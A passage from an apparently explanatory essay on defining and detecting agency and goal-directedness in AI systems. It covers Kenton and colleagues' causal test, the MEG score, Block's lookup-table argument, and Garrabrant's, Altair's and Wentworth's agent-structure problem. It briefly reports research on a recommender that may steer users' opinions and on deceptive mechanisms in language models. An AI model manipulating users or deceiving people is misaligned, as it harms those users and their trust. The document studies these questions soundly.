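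The procedure provably finds the right decisions and goals under some strong assumptions. Agents must choose the best available policy in every situation, and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must also be able to change how each variable depends on its causes in any way, and the agents must be able to respond to the change. If these assumptions don't hold, the procedure can identify decisions where there are none.

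The method casts doubt on at least one earlier safety argument. Everitt and colleagues proposed a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and argued that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the model is learned from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that in that case the recommender may be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

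### A thermostat and three carts

A thermostat fails the test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is too cold.

Suppose each trip of the parcel cart is one trial, and someone rewires the motor so that the command "east" drives the cart west and "west" drives it east. Controller A, the stored table, keeps sending "east" and presses the cart against the left-hand wall. Controller B, with its rules and its memory of the current trip, does the same. So does controller C, because its map shows where the squares are but not what the commands do. If an engineer adds a record of what each command does, and the cart corrects this record from experience, C will adapt its policy by starting its next trip with "west", and it will reach the depot.

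The procedure also shows what the improved C's goal is. If the depot closed, so that delivery no longer depended on where the cart went, C would still adapt to a rewired motor to reach the same square. Its goal is therefore to be on that square, and delivering parcels is the goal of whoever entered the destination.

Shutting the door gives a less clear result for B. The cart takes a detour because its sensor readings are different, but its rules haven't changed. An experimenter who recorded the cart's routes but not its sensor readings could mistake the detour for a change of policy.

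### Does a network with frozen weights adapt?

Suppose a neural network learns by trial and error to go right to reach cheese it can't see. Its weights, the numbers that determine its output, are then frozen. If the cheese is moved to the left, the network keeps going right, so it fails the test. But if the cheese had been on the left during training, the network would have learned to go left, so the network and its training process together pass.

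Kenton and colleagues accept both verdicts. They say the same of the thermostat, whose designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cools. They think that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness comes from the process that creates it, and that a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include that process.

The two verdicts don't conflict, since they are about different systems. But if the system includes the designer, nearly everything that people design passes the test. The payroll program and its author pass together, because the author would have written the program differently under other tax rules. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, accepted a similar result for the spinal reflex in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong. The reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so on his view it inherits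 its agency from evolution. He suggested a further category, "proper agents", for things that are agents in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, while an ant probably doesn't quite qualify. He described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

That category is closer to what people mean when they contrast an agent with a mere algorithm, but knowing that a system's weights are frozen isn't enough to tell whether it belongs. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) turns Kenton and colleagues' definition into three conditions that a system can meet to different degrees: it must generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The paper excludes the thermostat because it can't adapt, but counts a large language model as adaptive because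 it adjusts its responses to the earlier part of a conversation without changing its weights.

Suppose a language model attempts the same task repeatedly and can read a record of its earlier attempts. If someone changes what one of its software tools does, the model may start using the tool differently after a failure or two, even though its weights are the same. Its policy has changed if "policy" means the rule it follows within one attempt, but not if it means the rule that determines its next action from everything it has read, including the record of earlier attempts.

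Only the second reading makes the test useful. On the first reading, no program could adapt by itself, because the way it learns is already part of the rule that leads from its whole history to its next action. The improved C would therefore fail along with the table. Kenton and colleagues use the second reading for the mouse, which adapts between trials and follows a fixed rule within each one. By that standard, a frozen network can pass only if it carries over information from earlier trials.

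Passing this test wouldn't show that the goal is the network's own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reserves "agency" for behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system. Its experiments give some evidence of a causal mechanism for deception in language models, beyond the deceptive answers themselves. But a model that carries out an objective supplied from outside could have the same mechanism, and according to the paper, no known experiment rules this out.

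### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Like Orseau and colleagues' work, it builds on Dennett's intentional stance. MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

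A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome. Systems can pursue the same goal with different degrees of skill, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. Call this set of model policies Π. The score of the actual policy π is

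MEG_U(π) = max_{π′ ∈ Π} E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

The sum covers all the system's decisions, and |D| is the number of options at each one. The first logarithm measures how well a model policy π′ predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a random guess does. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows its actual policy, and "max" picks the model policy that predicts best.

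In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and each is equally likely. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The model policies go toward it with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), where β is how strongly the goal influences the choice. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets log ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19.

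| The mouse's policy | MEG for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always toward the cheese | 0.69 |
| Left or right at random | 0 |
| Always left | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it is trying to get the cheese doesn't help predict its moves, because it finds the cheese only half the time. The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always finds it, because neither is likely to do so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the cheese-avoider a negative score instead.

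If the observer doesn't know the utility function, they choose a set of candidates and take the highest score any of them gives. They can also specify only the variable the system might care about and allow every utility function over it. For the cheese there are effectively three: wanting it, wanting to avoid it and being indifferent. For more complicated outcomes, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network as an adjustable utility function and search for the version that predicts best. The search can miss the best version, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

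They tried both methods on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent toward it. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. The score for the known goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. An easier goal gives weaker evidence of purpose, as with the balloons in Orseau and colleagues' grid. When the search chose the utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 35, because the policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal and so fitted a narrower goal well. With a single square, the search averaged 34.3, below the real goal's 37.8, so in practice it can give only a lower bound.

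### What the score can and cannot separate

MEG avoids the empty goals that McGregor and colleagues' weaker test allows, because every policy scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that when there is no cheese, zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward cheese. Giving them all zero is right if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does. But a score based on getting cheese can't detect when a hungry mouse is searching for cheese that isn't there.

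The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If the "outcome" is the policy's own actions, any policy that involves no chance gets the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would not be very informative. The observer has to choose an outcome that the text brings about.

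Accidents are harder to exclude. Suppose a rock could have had any of ten sizes, only one of which would block the pipe. If an observer treats the size as a decision, a rock that blocks the pipe gets the highest possible score for stopping the water, log 10, or about 2.3. Widening the pipe would show that the rock doesn't adapt, but MEG depends only on what happens in the circumstances where the observer measures it. For the same reason, the cart's three controllers get equal scores on an ordinary day. MacDermott and colleagues call this the main drawback of their method compared with Kenton and colleagues', and suggest that measuring MEG under interventions may fix it.

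MEG scores also don't always distinguish a means from an end. If a system's actions affect one variable only through another, the intermediate variable scores at least as high as the final one. An agent that is goal-directed about next week can therefore look just as goal-directed about tomorrow. This is useful in practice, because an observer needn't wait until next week for evidence. Separating the two goals requires an intervention that cuts the link between them, such as closing the depot.

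A low score can come from lack of skill as well as lack of purpose. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by defining goal-directedness as how readily a model uses its capabilities. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the approach, the experimenter first measures the capabilities separately, then works out the best behaviour possible with them. Most of the models in the study did not make full use of their measured capabilities, so they fell short of full goal-directedness.

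### Who chooses the variables?

Both methods need someone to choose the variables. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the modeller leaves out only the readings, it becomes the goal. They accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables. The three answers are consistent in this case, though, because someone did design the blueprint to get a thermometer that would read correctly.

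The division into object-level and mechanism variables is a bigger problem. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can draw essentially the same model of the mouse with or without separate mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. When Kenton announced the paper in a forum post, *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), Ryan Carey objected that physical systems aren't already divided this way. Someone has to decide whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

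Everitt replied that repetition separates object-level variables from mechanisms. If a gambler plays the same slot machines repeatedly, the choice and the payout in each round are object-level variables, and whatever carries over and shapes the next round belongs to the mechanisms. This works well for the mouse and the cart, which have clear trials, but less well for a person's life, which doesn't divide into rounds. Roman Leventov, another commenter, added that people can change their policy in response to a single event, which breaks the assumption that mechanisms stay fixed within a round.

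Kenton expects that a model containing an agent will still contain at least one when its variables are made coarser, though he has no results on this. The number of agents can change, however. Some learning programs have an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts the reward for each one. In a detailed model of such a program, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, an actor that acts on the critic's predictions and a critic that tries to predict accurately. In a coarser model of the same program, they find one agent that pursues reward.

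Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point about goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If these goals always go together, we can't tell from its behaviour which one it has. An experimenter can swap the cheese for other food, but this tests only the alternatives someone has thought of. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, and that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that no finite set of experiments picks out a single goal from every possible description. If the mouse ignores the other food, hunger alone doesn't explain its behaviour, and that result doesn't depend on who runs the experiment.

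The experiments may be impractical. Nobody can change how a whole population reacts to recommendations and then wait for a recommender to adapt. MEG doesn't need an explicit causal model, but it does require being able to run different policies in the system's environment, and the calculation may be infeasible for large problems. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation needed to solve such cases grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

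Everitt answers that the definition's main value is conceptual. It describes an experiment that someone could run in principle, and he doesn't claim to have an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. The experiment gives the question a definite meaning once the variables are fixed, and it may be easy to run in a simulation. But even a perfect experiment would show only how a system responds to changed effects. A large enough lookup table, with rows for every history of trips with a rewired motor, would respond just as the improved C does.

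## If two systems behave alike, can only one of them be an agent?

A lookup table that copied the improved C would pass any purely behavioural test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind to argue for what he called psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. If he is right, two systems could behave alike, and would still do so if their inputs were different, while only one of them is intelligent, by which he means able to think or reason at all.

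### Block's lookup machine

Block criticised the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool, so he strengthened the test before arguing against it. In his version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. He chose "capacity" because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid can still think.

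He then described a machine with that capacity. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second party replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would reply. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth.

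The argument's first premise is that the machine can reply sensibly to anything. The second is that it isn't intelligent, since it only matches and copies. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". It follows that the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence. The first premise is true by construction, so the argument depends on the second.

Block extends the argument from conversation to action. Suppose a robot's cameras produce pictures made of a fixed number of black or white dots. Only finitely many sequences of pictures can then occur in a given time, and programmers could list in a table what to do after each one. Using only the table, the robot would act as a person would in every possible situation.

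Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology turns out to work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument against the lookup table rules out one kind of processing without requiring any other, and he admits that he can't say what the "richness" missing from the table is. So even if the argument carries over to agency, it shows only that a table isn't enough, not that an agent needs a world model, a goal and planning.

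### Is the programmers' intelligence the problem?

One objection is that we could credit any machine's intelligence to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as we have ours even though our parents produced us. But when his lookup machine makes a pun, one of its programmers has already thought of that exact pun for that conversation.

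Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what a system can do. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones seems a genius until we learn his method. Block concludes that performance can mislead us about intelligence even in the ordinary sense of the word.

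Block thinks the machine lacks intelligence because its processing is so elementary, although the story suggests that the trouble is where the table's answers came from. He says in a footnote that a table produced by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. The programmers explain only why the replies are so good.

A behaviourist can reject the second premise and call the machine intelligent. The example stipulates perfect behaviour, so nothing the machine does could show that this is a mistake. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, the machine doesn't behave as an intelligent person would, and the example fails.

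A behaviourist might argue that the table differs from a person because it is finite. A table of one-hour conversations contains nothing for the 61st minute. Block replies that people can't converse forever either, and that programmers could make the table long enough for any human lifespan. The behaviourist might answer that a person with unlimited memory and no fatigue could go on indefinitely. But Block argues that this answer requires the behaviourist to describe the internal mechanisms that would carry on, and so to give up on defining intelligence by behaviour alone.

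### How large would the table be?

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, each drawn from 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences (a figure he calls arbitrary). That allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

Much simpler tasks run into the same difficulty. Suppose a system receives one of two observations at each step, "too cold" or "warm enough", and runs for 100 steps. Its table needs two rows for the first step, four for the second, and so on:

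2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ − 2 ≈ 2.5 × 10³⁰

Even if each row took up only one carbon atom, the table would weigh about 50 tonnes. A table for 200 steps would weigh over 30,000 times as much as the Sun. A thermostat handles the same observations with one rule that works for any number of steps.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns this difference into a score. A lookup table's score is the base-2 logarithm of its number of rows divided by the number of bits it stores. A table of replies to every possible 100-word conversation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has 10⁴⁰⁰ rows and scores about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. That is low enough to rule out Block's machine as intelligent, but a table with two rows of one bit each scores ½. By this measure, a light switch is vastly more intelligent than a machine that can discuss philosophy, so the machine must lack something besides economical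 storage.

Block answers the complaint by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents claim to define intelligence, and a single possible counterexample refutes a definition. He adds that if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible, the whole table could fit inside a head. He also thinks a smaller machine might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person by combining some stored conversations with a few conversational tricks, though he concedes that the tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

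This is a good defence against defining a system by its behaviour, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that behaviour can be strong evidence of what is inside the system. If lookup tables of the required size can't exist, then nothing we meet that converses well for an hour is one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses similar reasoning when it argues that the lookup-table view of language models is highly implausible for the abilities it discusses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many courses on the philosophy of AI now begin with Block's psychologism.

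Dennett suggested building the limit on size into the definition of intelligence. At a conference in 1978, he proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because it puts a condition on the method as well as on the behaviour. That condition also qualifies the view in *Real Patterns* that a predictable pattern in someone's behaviour is enough for belief.

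Block also thought the amendment was ambiguous about whether a method must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it for long enough. Requiring a method to avoid it might exclude people, since our brains may only postpone it, but allowing postponement might let in a cleverly compressed table. He then imagined a computer that works out what you would do by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He doubts that this computer thinks, even though it might not need an exponential search, but he admits that his argument is incomplete. The computer is a worse counterexample than the table if the question is about agency. It reproduces your memories, plans and aims as it tracks your particles, so it isn't clear that it lacks any of the structure of an agent.

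### Is there an agent in the table's history?

Dovetail traces the problem within agent foundations to a short 2019 post in which the mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He didn't know how to define either term, and mostly doubted that any definitions would make the claim true, useful and faithful to the original question. As a starting point, he suggested an architecture that uses a world model to plan toward a goal. If "agent-like behaviour" is defined as whatever only such an architecture can produce, the claim is trivially true.

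Garrabrant doesn't accept a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample to his conjecture, because perhaps nobody can find a table that behaves like an agent without using an agent-like architecture to search for it. If we filled in each of 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows by tossing a coin between two actions, the chance of matching a given policy throughout would be one in 2 to the power of 2.5 × 10³⁰. Anyone who found a matching table could therefore be confident that something had selected its entries, which gives his suggestion some support. A program that prints every possible table isn't a counterexample either, because picking out the matching one takes the same selection. In his longer version of the conjecture, the agent-like architecture can therefore be in the program itself, its causal history or whatever process brought it to our attention.

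This deals with Block's cosmic accident by making the conjecture probabilistic, but it answers a different question from Block's. Suppose an engineer runs controller C on every possible history and prints the results as a table. The table has an agent in its history, but it still can't find a new route when the floor changes in a way the engineer never simulated. Its history explains why it works, but the table doesn't have C's structure.

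*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) makes the bolder claim that a function that always selects the best action must already contain a structure that predicts each action's outcome. That doesn't follow for a lookup table. Whoever compiled the table probably needed those predictions but could then discard them, because each row has to hold only the best action. The paper argues more convincingly that a system with only a table can do no better than naive interpolation when it meets an unfamiliar input or goal.

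A commenter applied Garrabrant's idea to the Sphex wasp. In the usual story, the wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow and goes in to inspect. If someone moves the cricket slightly, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and it will repeat this many times. The commenter asked whether the wasp isn't an agent, or is part of a larger agent that did its searching over generations of earlier wasps. If "world model" can mean anything that carries information about the environment, and "search" can mean any process that yields information about outcomes, the commenter thought the conjecture had to be true, because reliably getting a specific outcome requires information about it.

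Garrabrant wanted his definition to include evolution, but he suspected that evolution by itself can't produce much more than Sphex-like behaviour, and that anything more flexible requires evolution to create something that does its own searching. This second idea is more useful for telling agents from other algorithms. If the wasp counts as an agent because of its ancestors, so does nearly every living thing, as with the spinal reflex Everitt discussed. Whether an animal's own brain searches is a narrower question, with different answers for different animals.

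### Does Rice's theorem rule this out?

Garrabrant hoped to find a class of architectures that one could specify either by what the programs do or by how they are written. This seems to conflict with Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can tell from a program's text whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. So if one can always tell from the code whether a program has an agent-like architecture, the programs that have one can't be exactly the programs that behave in a certain way. Garrabrant thought that a probabilistic claim that accounts for a program's whole causal history might still be true.

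Rice's theorem covers arbitrary programs with unlimited inputs. If every policy runs for 100 steps and has to answer within a second, one could in principle check its behaviour completely by trying every history. The lookup table is a bigger problem, because any class defined purely by behaviour over a finite time that includes a planner also includes the table copied from it.

### Altair's formalisation

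In 2024, Alex Altair tried to turn the question into a claim that one could prove or disprove. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* came out of a project he led with six teammates, who didn't have enough time to prove a theorem. He looks for agent-like structure as defined earlier, with a world model that starts out uninformed and updates as observations come in.

He proposes running every policy from a large class in every environment from another class, scoring each policy and discarding those that score badly. He then asks how agent-like the remaining policies must be.

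| Object | What it does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Class of environments | Supplies the worlds in which each policy runs | How varied the worlds must be, and whether they involve chance |
| Class of policies | Includes tables, planners and everything in between | How to define policies so that their structure is visible, not only their behaviour |
| Performance | Gives each policy one number for how well it has done across all environments by a certain time | Whether this needs a full utility function or only a ranking of states |
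| Description length | Measures the size of each policy | Which language to write the policies in |
| Degree of agent structure | Runs from a lookup table, perhaps at zero, up to an ideal agent | The definition itself |

The environments have to vary, because a simple rule like following the wall works only in some of them. If the exit is in the middle of an open room, the wall-follower circles the room forever.

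Adding such rooms isn't enough. The cart's controller B, which predicts nothing, will eventually find the exit of any finite maze whose passages run both ways, so its performance is perfect if all that counts is getting out. To separate B from a planner, the score has to count wasted moves, or the class has to include traps from which B can't retrace its steps. The length of the run also matters. C has to explore on its first visit too if it has no map, but after many trips through the same maze its map gives it an advantage. Altair expects a similar pattern in general, with agents pulling ahead of simpler rules over longer runs.

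Varying the environments does not rule out a lookup table, so Altair also limits the program's description length. A table soon exceeds that limit as the running time grows. A shorter program with the same behaviour has to exploit some regularity in that behaviour, and Altair hopes to find agent structure in the part of the program that does this.

The cart example shows why a planner might do well under such a cap. Suppose each controller receives the depot's location and the state of the door. A table that covers every position and destination needs 14 × 14 rows with the door open and 13 × 13 with it shut. That makes 365 rows, which is small enough to be a sensible design. On a larger floor with twenty doors, the table has to cover about a million combinations of open and shut doors, while C's map needs only one entry per door and its search routine stays the same length.

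The result Altair would like has this form:

degree of agent structure ≥ f(length cap, running time, shortfall from ideal performance)

Anyone who knew the three quantities on the right could then calculate the minimum agent structure a policy must have. If the scale starts at zero, a function that always returns zero satisfies the inequality, so the result is interesting only if f rises. Altair hopes that f will approach the value for an ideal agent as the running time grows, the shortfall shrinks and the cap tightens.

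Difficulties remain even at this level. If the cap is too tight, no allowed policy performs well, so the cap must always allow at least one agent. After a fixed number of steps, only finitely many levels of performance are possible, so a threshold that keeps rising eventually eliminates every policy, which is why he measures the shortfall from ideal performance instead. The answer may also depend on how the three quantities change together. With two observations and ten steps, a table has only 2,046 rows and may well be shorter than a planner. A long enough run rules out the table only if the cap rises more slowly than the table grows.

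None of this is a proof. Altair specifies what type of object each item is (performance, for example, takes a policy and a time and returns a number), but leaves most of the items undefined. He says he doesn't yet have a conjecture, because a conjecture needs a definite truth value. He also allows that a family of policies might reach perfect performance in the limit with no agent structure, and says that a proof of this would be equally exciting.

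### Ruling out a table by its length

One small part of the programme has a proof. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025), written during a fellowship run by Altair, shows that when a black box seems to compute some function, testing it on finitely many inputs can never rule out a lookup table, but knowing the length of the program inside can.

A table has to represent every input and output on which someone has tested it. The entries can be in code, with shorter codes for more common entries, as long as the program can still tell them apart. If N inputs all have different outputs, and no string appears as both an input and an output, the table has 2N distinct entries. Each then takes about log₂(2N) bits on average, so the table takes at least

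2N × log₂(2N) bits

For a program of 10,000 bits, this passes the limit at N = 502. If the program answers 502 such inputs correctly, it can't be a lookup table, though it may still compute a different function that agrees on those inputs. Repeated outputs make the minimum smaller, so a tester should choose inputs with varied outputs.

Commenters objected that most real programs are part table and part calculation. A program that squares the last digit of a whole number might find the digit by arithmetic and then look up its square in a list of ten. Harwood agrees that such hybrids exist but doesn't count them as lookup tables, because they don't have a separate row for each input. The arithmetic uses a real pattern in the function. He calls his result a "(very weak!)" theorem about structure, which is fair because it rules out a lookup table without showing which other structure is present.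 The thermostat's rule and the wall-follower are also both much too short to be tables.

Harwood and Block disagree about a table that covers every input that could ever occur. Harwood sees little interesting difference between such a table and any other way of computing the function, while Block thinks the table leaves out what matters. But Harwood adds that people and language models can receive far more possible inputs than they could store, so a table of feasible size must go wrong somewhere, even if it behaves perfectly wherever anyone has tested it. On this view, internal structure matters because we can use it to predict what a system will do in situations where nobody has seen it act.

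### Wentworth's version

Altair built on an earlier statement of the problem by John Wentworth, another agent-foundations researcher. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) starts with a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of their possible states. Wentworth wants to show that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and a proof, with the prize set to fall to zero over about a year.

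Wentworth asks for a separate search process and world model. The search process takes in a goal from a broad range and returns a plan for reaching it, and it affects the rest of the system only through that exchange. It needn't try out actions one by one. The world model takes in observations and answers queries from the search process, though Wentworth doesn't specify what form the queries take.

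Taken literally, his definition of search still includes the lookup table. A list of ready-made routes, one for every pair of start and destination, also takes in a goal and returns a plan. So a proof would need some limit on the length of the system's parts as well as on the length of the whole system.

Wentworth gives no credit for theorems showing only that a system behaves as if it had a model or a goal. That excludes the good regulator theorem, which supposedly shows that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) agrees that the theorem falls short, because it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy is deterministic. Wentworth would accept a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to work in all such frameworks. He therefore rejects an appeal to Rice's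 theorem, because real agents and environments aren't arbitrary programs.

Readers proposed counterexamples that have no world model. A nuclear bomb reliably destroys everything around it, a virus can make a whole population cough, and a computer running an automated attack can take over many others. Another reader replied that the bomb does the same thing whatever its surroundings, that the virus succeeds only until people develop immunity or a vaccine, and that the attack works only until someone fixes the flaw it exploits. These replies depend heavily on the meaning of "robustly". Natural selection is a harder case because it keeps adapting to new obstacles but has no separate part that predicts or plans.

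In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint challenged the requirement of separate parts. His algorithm starts with a plan. It then samples many possible models of the world, scores each by how well it meets the modelling objective, and nudges the plan in the direction that would improve it if that model were true, giving more weight to better models. Repeating this should lead to the same plan that a separate modeller and planner would reach, yet the computer's memory never contains the system's overall picture of the world.

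Flint's algorithm uses models at every step, so it isn't an example of agency without models. It shows that the parts of an agent may be impossible to separate. Flint noted that his version generally needs more computation, and suggested trying to prove that the most efficient version keeps modelling and planning separate. This resembles Altair's cap, but with computing time in place of length.

The problem belongs to a wider programme that Wentworth began in 2021. A selection theorem describes which kinds of agents a process such as evolution, machine learning or economic competition will favour across a broad range of environments. His survey, *some existing selection theorems*, collects such results, but they don't settle the question of structure. Coherence theorems, for example, show that we can describe a strategy as maximising expected utility if no other strategy is at least as good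 in every case and better in some. According to LessWrong's *selection theorems* page, coherence theorems don't directly address selection, and a related result reveals very little about internal architecture.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that a system that does well on average at certain prediction tasks must have a memory that distinguishes between histories that call for different predictions. If the tasks depend on what came before, this rules out a system that responds only to its present input, but not a lookup table with a row for each history, since the table makes the same distinctions. Nayebi's method for recovering a world model when everything is observable also uses only a policy's choices, so a table that made the same choices would yield the same model.

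### What if the conjecture is true, or false?

If some version of the conjecture is true, an observer could infer that a system has a minimum amount of agent structure without looking inside it. Dovetail suggests that this could apply to machine learning, where training already brings systems to a measured level of performance. A proof would also support whichever definition of "agent" it used. Altair compares this to Claude Shannon's definition of information, which persuaded people partly because Shannon derived it from a few intuitive axioms.

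If the conjecture is true, agent structure would be hard to avoid in systems below a certain length that perform well over a long time in varied environments. Agents would then form a natural group, with blurred edges, that doesn't depend on how an observer describes them. Two systems could still behave alike when only one has the structure of an agent, because Altair's table would remain possible in principle. How much the conjecture implies about a particular neural network would depend on how much structure it guarantees at that network's length. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters has room for a great many special cases, so a limit that high might guarantee very little structure.

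If the conjecture is false, some compact systems steer reliably toward particular outcomes in a wide range of environments without anything like a world model, a goal or planning. Dovetail argues that these systems would be less dangerous than agents and that people could build them with more confidence. The missing structure alone doesn't establish this, because a system that reliably brings about a harmful outcome does the harm whatever is inside it. Lacking a planner would make it safer only if that limited what it could do when it met an unfamiliar obstacle, which would need its own proof. C and a table copied from it would still differ if the conjecture were false, but someone would have to look inside a system to find out which kind it is.

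## Must a system that can reach many goals contain a world model?

Nobody has proved that agent-like behaviour requires every part of an agent-like structure, but several theorems concern one part, the world model. They bear on a challenge from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* summarises his view as the claim that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action, without the system ever learning an explicit representation of its surroundings. For example, a robot that can look at a door doesn't have to store whether the door is open.

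The parcel cart's controller B takes a similar approach and gets round the shut door without a map. But it took 23 moves to find a depot one square away, which suggests that looking instead of using a map works less well when a system has to reach many goals.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved that models are compulsory in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), two decades before Brooks. They hoped to show that anyone designing a complex regulator, such as a control system for traffic around an airport, has to build a model, and that a brain has to do the same to keep its owner alive.

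A regulator acts to keep outcomes steady when something disturbs them. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's angle and the wind are disturbances, the bird and the gun belong to the system, and the regulator is whatever in the hunter's brain controls the shot. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as outcomes become harder to predict. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves lower entropy.

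The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. If it took the action with the more common outcome more often, the outcomes would be more predictable, so the regulator isn't optimal. For example, changing the frequencies of two outcomes from 60% and 40% to 70% and 30% lowers the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.88. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. Conant and Ashby call optimal regulators that keep the extra actions "unnecessarily complex".

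In the Good Regulator Theorem, a regulator is a "model" of a system if only its action is a function of the system's state. Wentworth (2021) objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator could meet this definition by copying its input to its output. *General agents contain world models* points out that the function can also be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing in every state counts as a model of the system.

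One reader of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagined streets that tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clear them sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the outcome varies. A regulator that does nothing gets full streets every time. The outcome then has zero entropy, so the theorem counts the regulator as good and as a model of the streets. Another reader replied that "good" here means only that the regulator keeps outcomes regular. That explains why the regulator that does nothing counts as good, but not why it counts as a model, since it needs no information about the streets.

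According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, more than 1,700 works have cited the 1970 paper, though people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, extends the complaint to a related principle in control theory. Thobani argues that the theorem and the principle both define "internal model" so broadly that the term covers systems that don't use one.

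### Making the regulator remember

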